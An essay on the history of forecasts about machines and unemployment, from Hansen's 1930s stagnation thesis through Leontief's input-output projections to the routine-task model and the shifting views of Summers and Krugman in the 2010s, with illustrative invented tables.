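In the summer of 1937, the recovery stopped. Unemployment was still well above 10 per cent when it began to climb again, and over four months output fell faster than at any time in American history, with the possible exception of 1920–21. Theories of the business cycle could explain a crash after a boom, but not one that came before the boom had arrived. Backhouse identifies this crash as the event that changed Hansen's thinking.

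Hansen gave his new explanation in December 1938 in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, printed as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939). He argued that full employment required enough investment to fill the gap between consumption and what the economy could produce. In the nineteenth century, new territory and a growing population had supplied perhaps half of that investment, in railways, houses and towns. But the frontier had closed, and the American population, which had grown by 16 million in the 1920s, was growing by only half as much in the 1930s. That left only new technology as an outlet for investment, and no industry on the scale of the railway or the car had appeared. He called the result secular stagnation, with "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and a core of unemployment that would not go away.

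This led Hansen to tell his fellow economists that there could be "no greater error" than to see technology as a major cause of unemployment. He answered calls for a moratorium on invention by saying that the country needed faster progress. He repeated the argument to a congressional committee in May 1939. The *Summary Statement of the Testimony of Dr. Alvin H. Hansen* (1939) estimates that it took capital outlays of about $18 billion a year to lift national income to $77 billion in the prosperous years from 1923 to 1929. But he added that firms set aside so much for depreciation that they could modernise their machinery without borrowing savings, so new techniques could spread while savings and workers sat idle.

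Hansen gradually shifted from blaming machines for unemployment to blaming weak demand. His 1931 and 1938 statements about machines can both be true, because displaced workers may not find new jobs automatically and still account for little of the unemployment of the 1930s. In the 1938 address he conceded that "we cannot discount the problem of technological unemployment". He did reverse his view of demand: in 1927 he held that too little purchasing power could not cause unemployment, but by 1939 he blamed a decade of unemployment on too little spending on plant and construction.

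Hansen was right about what had caused the unemployment. During the war, military spending rose to more than 40 per cent of national income and ended the Depression, even though the machines were still in use. But he was wrong to expect the cause to persist. Backhouse and Boianovsky (2015), in *Secular Stagnation*, describe how the forecast of chronic stagnation faded after the war as the world economy entered a period of unprecedented growth.

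### The automation scare

Alarm about machines returned with the first computers. In 1950 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted unemployment that would make the Depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He compared the automatic machine to slave labour, with which no paid worker could compete. According to a history of the debate in The American Interest, writers worried about how Americans would fill their leisure when the economy was strong, and about jobs when it was weak.

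The years after the 1958 recession were bad for jobs, although factory output grew briskly. In 1963 *Life* magazine photographed a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. *The American Interest* also reports that Walter Reuther, leader of the car workers' union, had regarded automation as more blessing than curse but increasingly called for retraining and aid to distressed towns as manufacturing jobs disappeared.

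In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, made up of 35 intellectuals, activists and technologists, sent President Lyndon Johnson an open letter. They described revolutions in weaponry, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, and focused mostly on the last. They blamed cybernation for unemployment, inequality and the growing number of people who had dropped out of the labour force. Productivity had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year for three years, and they expected it to grow even faster from then on. Because they thought workers would not earn enough to buy everything machines could produce, they proposed guaranteeing everyone an income, whether or not they worked.

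### Structure against demand

Economists in Washington were meanwhile having a more technical argument about the same unemployment. Structuralists such as Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, argued that machines had changed the kind of worker employers wanted, and that extra spending alone would not find jobs for the unskilled and poorly educated. The Council of Economic Advisers, which reports to the president, blamed weak demand and wanted a tax cut. According to an August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books, conservatives and Federal Reserve officials liked the structural diagnosis because it implied retraining instead of budget deficits, while writers on the left liked it because it seemed to show that capitalism needed drastic change.

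The essay uses figures to argue that weak demand was causing unemployment. If 70 million workers each produce 3 per cent more every year, the economy must add about two million jobs a year to keep the same number of people employed, and more for the young people entering the labour force. Output therefore had to grow by an estimated 4.5 per cent a year to stop unemployment from rising, but it had done so in only three of the previous eight years. Between 1957 and 1962 it grew by 3.1 per cent a year, and unemployment rose by about 200,000 people a year.

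There was also little sign of a technological leap. Output per hour had risen by 3 per cent a year since the war, against 2 per cent between 1909 and 1947, but the fastest gains came in farming, as underemployed people left the land for factory jobs. In manufacturing the post-war figure was 2.5 per cent. The federal government, one of the heaviest users of computers, had surveyed 1,325,000 of its employees and found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them in three years. Most of those displaced moved to other posts at the same grade, and at most 2 per cent, about 33 people, lost their jobs.

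Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, tested the structural explanation in 1964. If technology were making certain people unemployable, unemployment should have become more concentrated in the hardest-hit regions, industries and occupations. Solow found that regional variation in unemployment did not increase between 1950 and 1960, and that the relative unemployment rates of different occupations and industries did not change either.

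A rough test of the policy came when Congress passed the tax cut in February 1964. These are BLS's annual average unemployment rates:

| 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.8% |

Unemployment had stopped falling before the tax cut, then fell by nearly two percentage points in the three years after 1963. The figures do not isolate the effect of the tax cut, since by 1966 the government was also spending heavily on the war in Vietnam. But both raised demand, and neither took any computers out of use. If machines had made several million people unemployable, the extra spending should have raised prices and left those people idle.

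By the time Johnson's National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress reported in 1966, high unemployment had largely disappeared and officials were worrying about labour shortages and inflation. The commission dissented from the view that the economy was on the verge of transformation. It found that the recent jump in productivity was smaller than it had looked and had other causes besides technology. A survey of the 36 largest industries suggested that 16 were unlikely to automate at all in the next decade. The commissioners blamed unemployment mostly on governments that had failed to keep the economy growing.

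They did, however, call technological change "a major factor in the displacement and temporary unemployment of particular workers" (quoted in Akst, *Automation Anxiety*, 2013). They also asked whether it might leave many unskilled and poorly educated people with no future job openings.

### Heilbroner and Simon

Robert Heilbroner, an economist on the Triple Revolution committee, did not accept this reassurance. In 1965 he argued that machines had already transformed farms and factories and were now taking over office workers' sorting, filing and checking. As they duplicated more and more tasks, he wrote, "it is human labor itself" that would gradually become redundant. In 1966 he also argued that even if most people could become "psychiatrists, artists, or whatever", total demand for goods and services would eventually reach a ceiling, and so would employment. Keynes had also expected people's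 needs to reach a limit, but he had welcomed the prospect.

The evidence does not establish that Heilbroner reversed his forecast in either direction, even if his argument changed. He would count as a convert to alarm only if his 1962 survey of the historical debate over machinery had forecast that displaced workers would go on finding other jobs. In 1995 he wrote the foreword to Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work*, a book in the same vein as his essays of the 1960s, which suggests that his view stayed consistent over thirty years.

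Heilbroner's opponent in 1966 was Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. Simon expected the average American family to earn $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after the turn of the century. Heilbroner projected the 3 per cent growth rate a century ahead, to $224,000, and said people could not spend so much unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied that, with a little warning, people would find reasonable ways to spend it "without vomiting". He called automation a bogeyman that took up worry people should save for poverty, population and the bomb.

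Simon was right that demand would not run out, but he overestimated incomes. He forecast an average family income for 2006 of more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars, far above the actual figure. His forecast about machines was much less accurate. In a prediction that The American Interest dates to 1956, he said that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". The United States had only about 16,000 computers by the mid-1960s, and in 1976 no machine was close to having that ability.

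He was badly wrong about what machines would be able to do but right about employment. Being right about employment supports his optimism less than it seems to. He expected people to keep their jobs alongside machines that could do everything. Those machines did not arrive, so the following decades tested only the easier claim that people would keep their jobs alongside machines that could do a few things.

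### Why a slump looks like displacement

In both scares people saw high unemployment and new machines together and took one as the cause of the other. The unemployment rate cannot settle the matter, because it measures how many people lack work and not why. Employment grows at roughly the rate of output minus the rate of output per worker, so it falls either when output slows or when output per worker accelerates. Take an economy, with invented numbers, that starts with 5 per cent unemployment and a labour force growing by 1 per cent a year:

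| | Normal year | Weak spending | Faster machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Growth of output per worker | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Growth of employment | 1% | −2% | −2% |
| Unemployment at the end of the year | 5.0% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

The first two rows distinguish a slump from a wave of automation, which the last two alone cannot do. Hansen noted in his 1938 address that American national income had fallen from $80 billion to $40 billion at the bottom of the Depression. Part of that drop reflected lower prices, but the country was also making far fewer goods. Machines that displace workers don't explain that fall in output, because they let a country make the same goods with fewer people. "The Triple Revolution" did consider productivity, but it treated three good years as a permanent trend.

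In practice, job losses from weak demand and from mechanisation overlap. Slichter argued in 1929 that poor sales push firms to mechanise, and the 1965 essay likewise notes that companies often raise efficiency when business turns down. This may be partly why layoffs still cluster in recessions. A slump can therefore bring forward some real displacement, and the people affected may not get their old jobs back when spending recovers. A fall in the unemployment rate shows that they or others have found work, or have stopped looking.

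### The people left behind

The structuralists' best reply rests on that last possibility and on a national rate being an average. Daniel Bell, a sociologist who served on the 1966 commission, had dismissed predictions of a jobless population as "silly" in a book ten years earlier. But in that book he also expected that many older workers would never find suitable jobs again and that small areas would become depressed as old industries faded.

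Statistics that few people were watching in 1966 later showed the kind of harm that the structuralists had predicted, and it was not confined to small areas. Akst cites the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 per cent for men who had not finished high school. The share of men outside the labour force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 per cent. Early retirement explains some of this increase, and Akst attributes the lost jobs to both trade and technology, so the figures do not show how much machines contributed.

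The harm also came later than they had predicted. Solow's test contradicted their prediction in the 1950s, and The American Interest dates automation's heavy toll on American industry to the years after the recession of 1973–74, when the public argument had already lapsed. Whether technological unemployment occurred depends partly on how the term is defined. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, point out that some economists apply it to particular groups of workers and others only to the national unemployment rate, so the same lost occupation can confirm or refute the hypothesis.

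Official opinion moved towards Killingsworth's view. Killingsworth (1979) recalled that the latest unemployment rate was 5.6 per cent when the Council's chairman blamed weak demand in 1963, and 5.7 per cent when a later chairman called for policies aimed at structural problems in 1978. Neither chairman reversed himself, but the Council's position had changed almost completely while the unemployment rate was nearly the same.

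## Leontief and the computer, 1979–1990s

The structuralists of the 1960s had worried about workers whose skills no longer suited employers, but Wassily Leontief, a Russian-American economist, came to worry about workers in general. He had won the Nobel prize in 1973 for input-output analysis, a method of calculating how much each industry must produce to supply both its final customers and the other industries. In 1979 he warned a congressional committee that machines might leave many people without work. His standing as an economist made him harder to dismiss than the Triple Revolution committee had been.

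### What worried Leontief

In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) argued that machines had been displacing labour since the steam engine, but that workers had absorbed much of the loss by choosing shorter hours. In American manufacturing the average week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. If everyone had kept working 67 hours, employers could have done the same work with 37 per cent fewer people. Leontief called this shortening of hours "voluntary" technological unemployment and thought it benign.

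Then the working week stopped shrinking, and in 1977 it was still 41.8 hours, even after adjusting for longer holidays. Machines had kept improving, so he expected the next losses of work to be involuntary. He did not think investment could make up for them, because new jobs needed more and more capital. One of his researchers had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and employed fewer than fifty men per shift, which is more than $3 million a job even with three shifts a day.

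The stalled working week is weaker evidence than Leontief supposed. It was also flat in the 1960s, when unemployment averaged 4.6 per cent (Bartlett 1984, *Is Industrial Innovation Destroying Jobs?*). People can take the gains from better machines as more goods instead of more leisure, and still all have jobs. The economics blog Conversable Economist makes a related criticism, that Leontief said very little about new products and the industries that grow up to make them.

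His other two signals appeared in an essay for *Scientific American* in September 1982. One was that electronic machines were taking over "the functions of the human nervous system", in services as well as in factories. The other was that unemployment had been rising from one business cycle to the next, which was true when he wrote it. Unemployment passed 10 per cent in the month the essay came out.

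Leontief had written about machines and work for the same magazine thirty years earlier, in "Machines and Man" (1952). There is little evidence that he changed his mind between the two essays. A reversal would require him to have forecast in 1952 that displaced workers would keep finding other jobs, but Bartlett cites both essays as evidence that Leontief was largely sceptical about automation's effects. In his 1979 article, Leontief named Mill as an economist who had changed his mind about machinery, but mentioned no such change of his own.

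The evidence Leontief could cite did change. In 1952 the working week had been flat for only a few years, and unemployment was low. By 1982 he could point to a working week that had been flat for more than three decades and to a deep recession. He also became more certain. In 1979 he wrote of an "incipient threat", and in a newsletter of April 1983 he called it "a simple fact" that the economy would need fewer people.

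### Workers and horses

In debates about automation, Leontief is now best known for comparing workers to horses. He made the comparison most fully in a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, which the blog Fabius Maximus reproduces. He wrote that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. The claim that displaced workers will necessarily find jobs in another industry, he argued, was as invalid as the same claim about horses.

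Wicksell had answered Ricardo by arguing that displaced workers would bid wages down until other employers hired them. Leontief replied that a farmer could have put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses less, but not for long, because tractors kept getting better and horses need a minimum amount of feed. Wages also have a floor, and he thought people would tolerate only small cuts.

Leontief also used horses to show that rising output per worker does not prove that employers value workers more. If you divide a constant harvest by a shrinking number of horses, the "productivity" of each horse rises every year until the farmer sells the last one. He gave the example of a telephone exchange where automatic switchboards replace the operators one by one, and output per operator becomes infinite when the last one leaves.

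But people can vote, and Leontief thought this would lead to a different solution. If horses could have joined a political party, he joked, Congress would have found the money to put 20 million of them out to pasture. For people he proposed shorter hours, with the government topping up their pay. He opposed making employers pay the difference, because higher labour costs would lead them to buy machines sooner.

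The main objection to Leontief's comparison of workers to horses is that people can do new kinds of work and horses could not. When the tractor arrived, horses had no other job on the farm or in the city that they did better than an engine. Displaced people can sometimes move into new tasks that a machine creates, a reinstatement effect that Leontief's account largely omits. He did acknowledge that richer consumers buy more services, which had created many jobs. But he expected this job growth to slow once services made up most of the economy, while computers kept replacing service workers too.

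The objection works only if new tasks keep appearing and people keep doing them better than machines. Later economists have modelled both possibilities. The paper *Robocalypse Now* contrasts a model by Acemoglu and Restrepo with one by Daniel Susskind. In the first, firms invent new uses for labour as it becomes less scarce. In Susskind's, they do not, and workers are bound to end up worse off. In the model in *Robots Are Us* (2017), smart machines can even shrink the economy over time, because the people they displace can no longer afford what the machines make. So what happened to horses could happen to workers, but the comparison doesn't show whether it will.

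### The microchip debate

Leontief was writing during a wider argument about the microprocessor, which had made computers small and cheap enough to put in a machine tool or on a desk. Two British authors had already published *The Collapse of Work* when Levitan and Johnson surveyed the forecasts in *The future of work* in September 1982. Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University had estimated that existing robots could do nearly 7 million factory jobs, a third of all manufacturing employment. A car maker could run a robot for $6 an hour, compared with $20 an hour for a skilled worker's pay and benefits.

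Other people in the industry expected far less. A professional group, Robotics International, polled 100 makers and users of robots and concluded that robots would replace 440,000 workers by 1990, of whom all but 5 per cent would be retrained. Joseph Engelberger, who ran the largest American robot maker, said that replacing even 5 per cent of blue-collar workers in the Western industrial countries would cost $3 billion a year for forty years. His caution is more persuasive because he had a commercial interest in predicting a boom.

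Much of the disagreement arose because researchers were answering different questions. The National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987), an expert panel's review of the research, compared two studies of robots. Robert Ayres and Steven Miller estimated that existing robots could displace 1.5 million manufacturing workers and that up to 4 million jobs could disappear by 2005. H. Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt estimated that robots would displace 68,000 to 134,000 workers by 1990. Ayres and Miller asked which jobs robots would be able to do and based their answer on 16 firms, nearly all in the car industry. Hunt and Hunt estimated how fast firms would buy robots.

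The caution about adoption was justified. A third study, by David Howell, projected job losses for six possible numbers of robots in 1990. The lowest was 72,000 robots, but American industry had just over 25,000 in 1986.

Forecasts for offices varied as widely. A team led by J. David Roessner projected that automation could displace as much as 40 per cent of the 1980 clerical workforce in banking and insurance by 2000. The team expected voice recognition to be widely used by 1992 and software to be writing itself by 1998. Hunt and Hunt, reviewing the same field, found "no persuasive evidence" that clerical jobs would decline significantly. Good data were scarce, and in 1982 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, admitted that it had not verified most of the material in its study of automation and that much of it was the opinion of people involved in the field.

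### How the input-output projection worked

Counting the jobs a computer removes from one office misses the people who build the computer and their suppliers. Leontief designed his method to capture these links between industries. He and the economist Faye Duchin applied it to automation in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986).

They took final demand, meaning what households, the government and foreign customers buy, from outside the model. The model then calculated how much each industry would have to invest in buildings and equipment.

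Next they calculated how much every industry had to produce. The outputs have to be solved together, because insurers need computers and computer makers need insurance. If x is the list of industries' outputs, y is final demand including investment, and A is a table of how much of every other industry's product each industry uses per unit of output, then x = Ax + y.

Finally, they multiplied each industry's output by the number of workers it needed per unit. Gehrke (1998), in *Alfred Kähler's Die Theorie der Arbeiterfreisetzung durch die Maschine*, writes this step as e = Lx, where x is output, L is a table of labour requirements by occupation and e is the resulting number of workers. The model covered 89 industries and 53 occupations.

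An invented economy has two industries, machines and insurance. Customers want 150 units of machines and 180 of insurance. Making each unit of machines takes a tenth of a unit of insurance. Insurers at first work on paper and use no machines. After they computerise, each unit of insurance takes a quarter of a unit of machines but 30 per cent less labour.

| | Paper offices | Computerised offices |
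|---|---|---|
| Final demand: machines, insurance | 150, 180 | 150, 180 |
| Output of machines | 150 | 200 |
| Output of insurance | 195 | 200 |
| Workers making machines (4 per unit) | 600 | 800 |
| Workers in insurance (10 per unit, then 7) | 1,950 | 1,400 |
| All workers | 2,550 | 2,200 |

The insurers shed 550 people, but the machine makers hire 200, so the economy needs 350 fewer workers, a fall of about 14 per cent. Counting only the insurers' cuts would overstate the loss by more than half.

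Leontief and Duchin ran the calculation for several scenarios. The reference scenario assumed no technical progress after 1980. The others varied how fast computers spread, how fast final demand grew, or both. According to the National Academies' summary, widespread use of computers would leave employment in 2000 about 8 to 12 per cent below the level needed to produce the same output with unchanged technology.

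The two economists set the labour savings by judgement before running the model. For word processors, reported savings ranged from 20 per cent of labour upwards, and they chose 80 per cent. They assumed that 70 per cent of typists would have the machines by 1990, which implies 56 per cent fewer typists for the same amount of typing. They also assumed that word processing would create no lasting extra work, although one reason offices buy word processors is to produce more drafts and more letters.

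### The assumption about demand

The most important assumption was that cheaper production would not lead customers to buy more. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units, and a new machine cuts the labour in each unit by 20 per cent. If customers still want 100 units, the firm needs only 80 workers. If they want 125 units, it still needs 100 workers (125 × 0.8).

Whether customers buy 25 per cent more depends partly on how far the price falls. If labour is the firm's only cost, the price can fall by 20 per cent, and customers who spend the same amount as before get 25 per cent more units. If labour is half the cost, the price falls by 10 per cent, the same spending buys 11 per cent more, and the firm needs 89 workers.

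Leontief and Duchin assumed the first case, in which demand is fixed and 80 workers remain. They did let final demand grow over time, but they set that growth outside the model, and it did not depend on computers making anything cheaper. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987), in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, identified the missing feedback from prices to demand as a drawback of the model. Leontief and Duchin's calculation included the displacement effect and the jobs in building computers, but not the productivity effect.

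Technical change has affected employment differently across industries. The National Academies' panel cited a study of five American industries between 1960 and 1980, which found that lower prices raised sales enough for technical change to increase employment in coal mining, iron mining and aluminium, but not in steel or cars. Even the case of telephone operators, Leontief's favourite example, is less clear-cut than he suggested. At Bell Canada, direct dialling cut the labour needed per call between 1952 and 1972, most of all in the least skilled occupations, but employment in the occupations studied grew because traffic grew faster than labour per call fell. By the mid-1980s, however, the BLS was forecasting that American operators' jobs would decline.

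Extra demand would have had to raise output by about 9 per cent to offset a projected labour saving of 8 per cent, and by about 14 per cent to offset one of 12 per cent. Spread over the twenty years from 1980, that is only 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of extra growth a year.

The comparison with frozen technology also made the result look more dramatic than it was. Output per worker in modern America has never stayed flat for twenty years. If it grows by 2 per cent a year, slower than in the post-war decades, the labour needed per unit of output falls by a third over two decades, far more than the 8 to 12 per cent that Leontief and Duchin attributed to computers. Because they let only computer technology advance, they even projected that farm employment would rise.

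The book's conclusion was milder than Leontief's essays. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, he and Duchin wrote that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy made a smooth transition. This was not a reversal, because his 1983 chapter gave no date for the decline of human labour. But his only forecast with both a date and a calculation was much less alarming than the horse comparison.

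### What happened after 1983

Unemployment stayed above 10 per cent until June 1983 and then fell. It was at or below 5.5 per cent for periods in the late 1980s, the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. In 2000, the last year of Leontief and Duchin's projection, it averaged 4.0 per cent. The participation rate rose from 64.0 per cent in 1983 to 67.1 per cent in 2000, on BLS's figures, so unemployment had not fallen because people had given up looking for work. Over the same period, computers spread through almost every office in the country.

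Leontief's forecast of slowly but steadily rising structural unemployment was wrong. He had noticed unemployment climbing from one cycle to the next, but that pattern ended soon after he pointed it out. As in the 1930s and the early 1960s, a forecaster had seen high unemployment alongside new machines and blamed the machines too much. The book's forecast of no dramatic unemployment by 2000 proved right. Nobody can check its figure of 8 to 12 per cent directly, because it comes from a comparison with a hypothetical economy whose technology stopped changing in 1980.

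Leontief's remarks about who would gain have held up better than his forecast of unemployment. He wrote in 1983 that the new machinery "will not benefit everyone equally", and asked how society would distribute the income. In the following decades wage inequality rose and opportunities for less-skilled workers shrank. Conversable Economist, which rejects his unemployment forecast, credits him with seeing this problem. The National Academies' panel was right about jobs but not concerned enough about pay. It had judged in 1987 that there was little evidence that technology, rather than slow economic growth, was making incomes more unequal.

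Rising wage inequality only partly confirms what Leontief said. He forecast more specifically that labour's share of national income would probably fall as computers spread, leaving a larger share for owners. Wage inequality is a division among workers, so it can widen while labour's share stays the same. It can also widen for reasons unrelated to computers, such as foreign competition or weaker unions. Leontief's own example of a painless transition was an Iowa farm family that had replaced its horses with machinery. The family worked fewer hours and lived better because it owned the machines. He said little about the farm families who had left the land and did not own the machines that replaced them. They were the majority, since farming's share of American employment fell from between a quarter and 30 per cent in the early 1930s to only 2 or 3 per cent by 1982.

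## Robots, routine tasks and the 47 per cent figure, 2003–2019

Leontief wrote in 1983 that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. Twenty years later, three American economists started from nearly the same premise but reached a much less alarming conclusion. They argued that computers take over the parts of work that follow rules and make the people who do the rest more valuable.

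### The routine-task model

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Record-keeping and repetitive assembly are routine, while legal writing, managing people, cleaning a building and driving a truck are not. The distinction draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell." Most adults can drive through city traffic but cannot state the rules they follow, so programmers have no explicit rules to code.

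The model behind this gives output as Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, where L_R is routine labour, C is computers, L_N is non-routine labour and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of non-routine labour. Computers are added to routine labour, so they are perfect substitutes for it. When computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, and pay for routine work falls in line with the computer's price. The extra routine input makes each hour of non-routine work more productive, so its pay rises and workers who can switch to it do so. The model has no unemployment, because every worker supplies a fixed amount of labour and picks the better-paid kind.

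Autor and colleagues tested the model by matching a government dictionary of job requirements to American census and survey data. Measured against the 1960 distribution of job tasks, the average job fell from the 52nd percentile to the 44th in routine cognitive work between 1980 and 1998, and rose from the 53rd to the 62nd in managing and dealing with people. The changes were concentrated in industries that computerised quickly. They estimated that the model explained 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

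Not everyone accepted that computers were the cause. The Washington Examiner's *Economists* describes a study from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, which found that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since the 1950s, both in decades when median wages rose and in decades when they fell. Because the decline began before personal computers existed, it is hard to attribute to them.

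### The left turn

In a 2004 book, two of the three economists, Levy and Murnane, used a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic as their example of a task that computers could not be programmed to do. They found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce the driver's behaviour.

Levy and Murnane (2005) had considered machine learning in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*. They counted as rules the statistical patterns that software extracts from past cases, such as those a mortgage program used to predict default from fourteen items on an application form. They put a driver's left turn in a harder category, alongside writing a legal brief, because the driver combines what he sees and hears with the feel of the brake and the steering wheel. They hedged their claim that nobody could put such tasks into rules with the words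 "at least today".

At first, events supported them. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over 150 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant covered less than eight. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In October 2010 Google announced that its converted Toyotas had driven more than 140,000 miles on American roads with only minor help from the person at the wheel, including more than 1,000 miles with no help at all.

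The mistake has two possible explanations. One is that driving was more routine than it looked, and engineers found the rules by collecting enough data. This keeps the model intact, but it means nobody can tell whether a task is routine until a machine has tried it, so the category is a poor guide to the future. The other is that a machine need not do a task the way a person does. Autor and colleagues had made this point in a footnote, noting that cash machines had taken over much of a bank teller's work without being able to check a signature.

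The forecast about capability failed within six years, but drivers kept their jobs for much longer. Handel, a researcher at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, notes in the presentation *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work* that optimism about driverless cars cooled around 2019. That year Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expected cars to drive without supervision "sometime next year". By 2025 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, and the United States still had about two million heavy-truck drivers.

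### Brynjolfsson and McAfee

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT were among those surprised by self-driving cars. According to a review of their second book in The Economist (2014), they had until recently felt certain that a computer could not drive. They then rode in one of the cars and found its performance flawless and boring.

Their first book, *Race Against the Machine* (2011), compares Levy and Murnane's passage about the left turn with Google's announcement. An extract in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012) also describes IBM's Watson beating the two best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and one company's trial in which about 90 per cent of customers and staff found automatic translations of their online chats useful.

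To explain why the surprises came together, Brynjolfsson and McAfee borrowed the story of a man who asks a king for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The quantities stay manageable for half the board and then become absurdly large. They started the count in 1958, when American statisticians first recorded investment in information technology, and assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months. The 32 doublings of the first half of the board take 48 years, so the second half starts in 2006. That date depends on the starting year they chose, and a count from 1950 would have given 1998.

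Brynjolfsson and McAfee had reversed a forecast about what machines could do. The evidence that they were once certain of it is their own later recollection, and the nearest dated statement of that view is by Levy and Murnane. On jobs, Brynjolfsson and McAfee moved from a demonstration of what machines could do to a warning that many workers would lose out. They supported the warning with separate evidence that output per worker had kept growing while employment and typical incomes had not. Brynjolfsson told McKinsey that the old link between productivity, incomes and jobs had broken. But they were writing soon after the worst recession since the 1930s, which had depressed employment regardless of what machines were doing.

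### Summers loses his certainty

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, described his change of mind in a 2013 lecture, published as *Economic Possibilities for Our Children* (Summers, 2014). As a student at MIT in the early 1970s, he learned that the automation debate had two sides. The "stupid" people thought the jobs would disappear, while the "smart" people, whose champion was Robert Solow, understood that more output meant more income and therefore more demand. Summers believed the "smart" side until a few years before the lecture, in which he said, "I'm not so completely certain now."

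He pointed to two signals, the self-driving car and a chart of American men aged 25 to 54, the group society most expects to work. In the 1950s and 1960s about one in twenty of these men had no job. After removing the effect of the business cycle and extending the trend, he expected between one in six and one in seven to be without work a decade later.

That projection has held up fairly well. According to BLS figures, a little under one in seven of these men had no job in 2023. But the chart is weak evidence about the effect of computers, because the rise began well before they were common, and Summers himself mentioned disability insurance as another influence. The share without a job had also fallen from about one in six in 2013, when the economy was still recovering.

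His more lasting contribution was a small piece of algebra. Economists usually write output as Y = F(K, L), where K is capital and L is labour. With only those two ingredients, more machines must raise wages, because each worker has more equipment. Summers changed it to Y = F(βK, L + λ(1 − β)K). A fraction β of the machines still helps workers. The rest replace them, and each replacement machine does the work of λ people. (His β is unrelated to the one in the routine-task model.)

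An invented example has 100 workers and 900 machines, and output is the square root of the product of assisting machines and labour. Four machines can do one person's work, so λ is a quarter. Owners move machines from assisting people to replacing them until both uses earn the same return.

| | Machines can only assist | Machines can also replace |
|---|---|---|
| Machines assisting workers | 900 | 650 |
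| Machines replacing workers | 0 | 250 |
| Labour, human and machine | 100 | 162.5 |
| Output | 300 | 325 |
| Wage per worker | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Total wages | 150 | 100 |
| Income of the machines' owners | 150 | 225 |

Output rises by 8 per cent and wages fall by a third. The owners gain 75 and the workers lose 50, so the owners could compensate the workers in full and still gain 25, but nothing in the market obliges them to.

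Like Summers, Autor and colleagues added machines to labour inside a bracket, but their equation also contains a second kind of labour, which machines make more valuable. Whether machines help or hurt workers as a whole therefore depends on how much of that second kind of work survives. Summers expected that over the next generation some people might be unable to earn enough to live on.

Summers also saw a limit on how much machines could transform. An industry shrinks when it becomes very productive and customers do not want much more of its product. Candle-making was once an important trade, but people want only so much light because they like the dark at night, and producing light now employs hardly anyone. Between the early 1980s and 2012 the official price index for televisions fell from 100 to 5, while the index for college tuition rose from 100 to 706. Work moves to industries such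 as health care and education, where productivity grows slowly. This helped him reconcile fears of machines taking every job with complaints that productivity was barely growing.

Summers revised his forecast but did not reverse it, if a reversal requires two statements that cannot both come true. He had been sure that automation was harmless and came to doubt it, but he gave no probability that would show whether he now thought harm more likely than not.

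### Krugman, there and back

Paul Krugman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2008, had fiercely defended the old position. In a 1998 collection of essays he attacked the lump of labour fallacy. American railways then carried more freight than in 1980 with barely a third as many workers, but he denied that the same would happen across the whole economy.

By March 2011 Krugman was writing about a "hollowing out" of middle-wage jobs, in a column that History of Information's *Krugman Discusses the Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Automation on Jobs* quotes. His views changed more in December 2012, in a post that Angry Bear's *Paul Krugman changes his mind on impacts of automation* reproduces at length. He explained that when he wrote about inequality twenty years earlier, the division of income between workers and owners had not looked like a big issue. That had since changed, he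 wrote, and not enough people had noticed, "me included!"

Two days after that post, Krugman (2012) noted in *Robots and robber barons* that profits were at a record while the economy was still deeply depressed. The pay gap between graduates and other workers had hardly changed for years, so he argued that a shortage of skills could not explain why workers were losing ground. Robots were making computer motherboards, which brought some factories back to America but few jobs. He also offered growing monopoly power as a rival explanation, and admitted he did not know how much either one mattered. He cited Ricardo's chapter on machinery in support, but dated it to 1817, four years too early.

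In the same month, in *Is Growth Over?*, Krugman (2012) also wrote that he had once had much sympathy for the economist Robert Gordon's view that the great days of growth were past, but now thought Gordon's pessimism about technology was wrong. Another column of that period (Krugman 2013, licensed reprint) went furthest on jobs, saying that smart machines would "reduce the demand for people — including smart people." In June, in *Sympathy for the Luddites*, Krugman (2013) concluded that education was no longer the answer to inequality and proposed a guaranteed minimum income, funded partly by taxes on profits.

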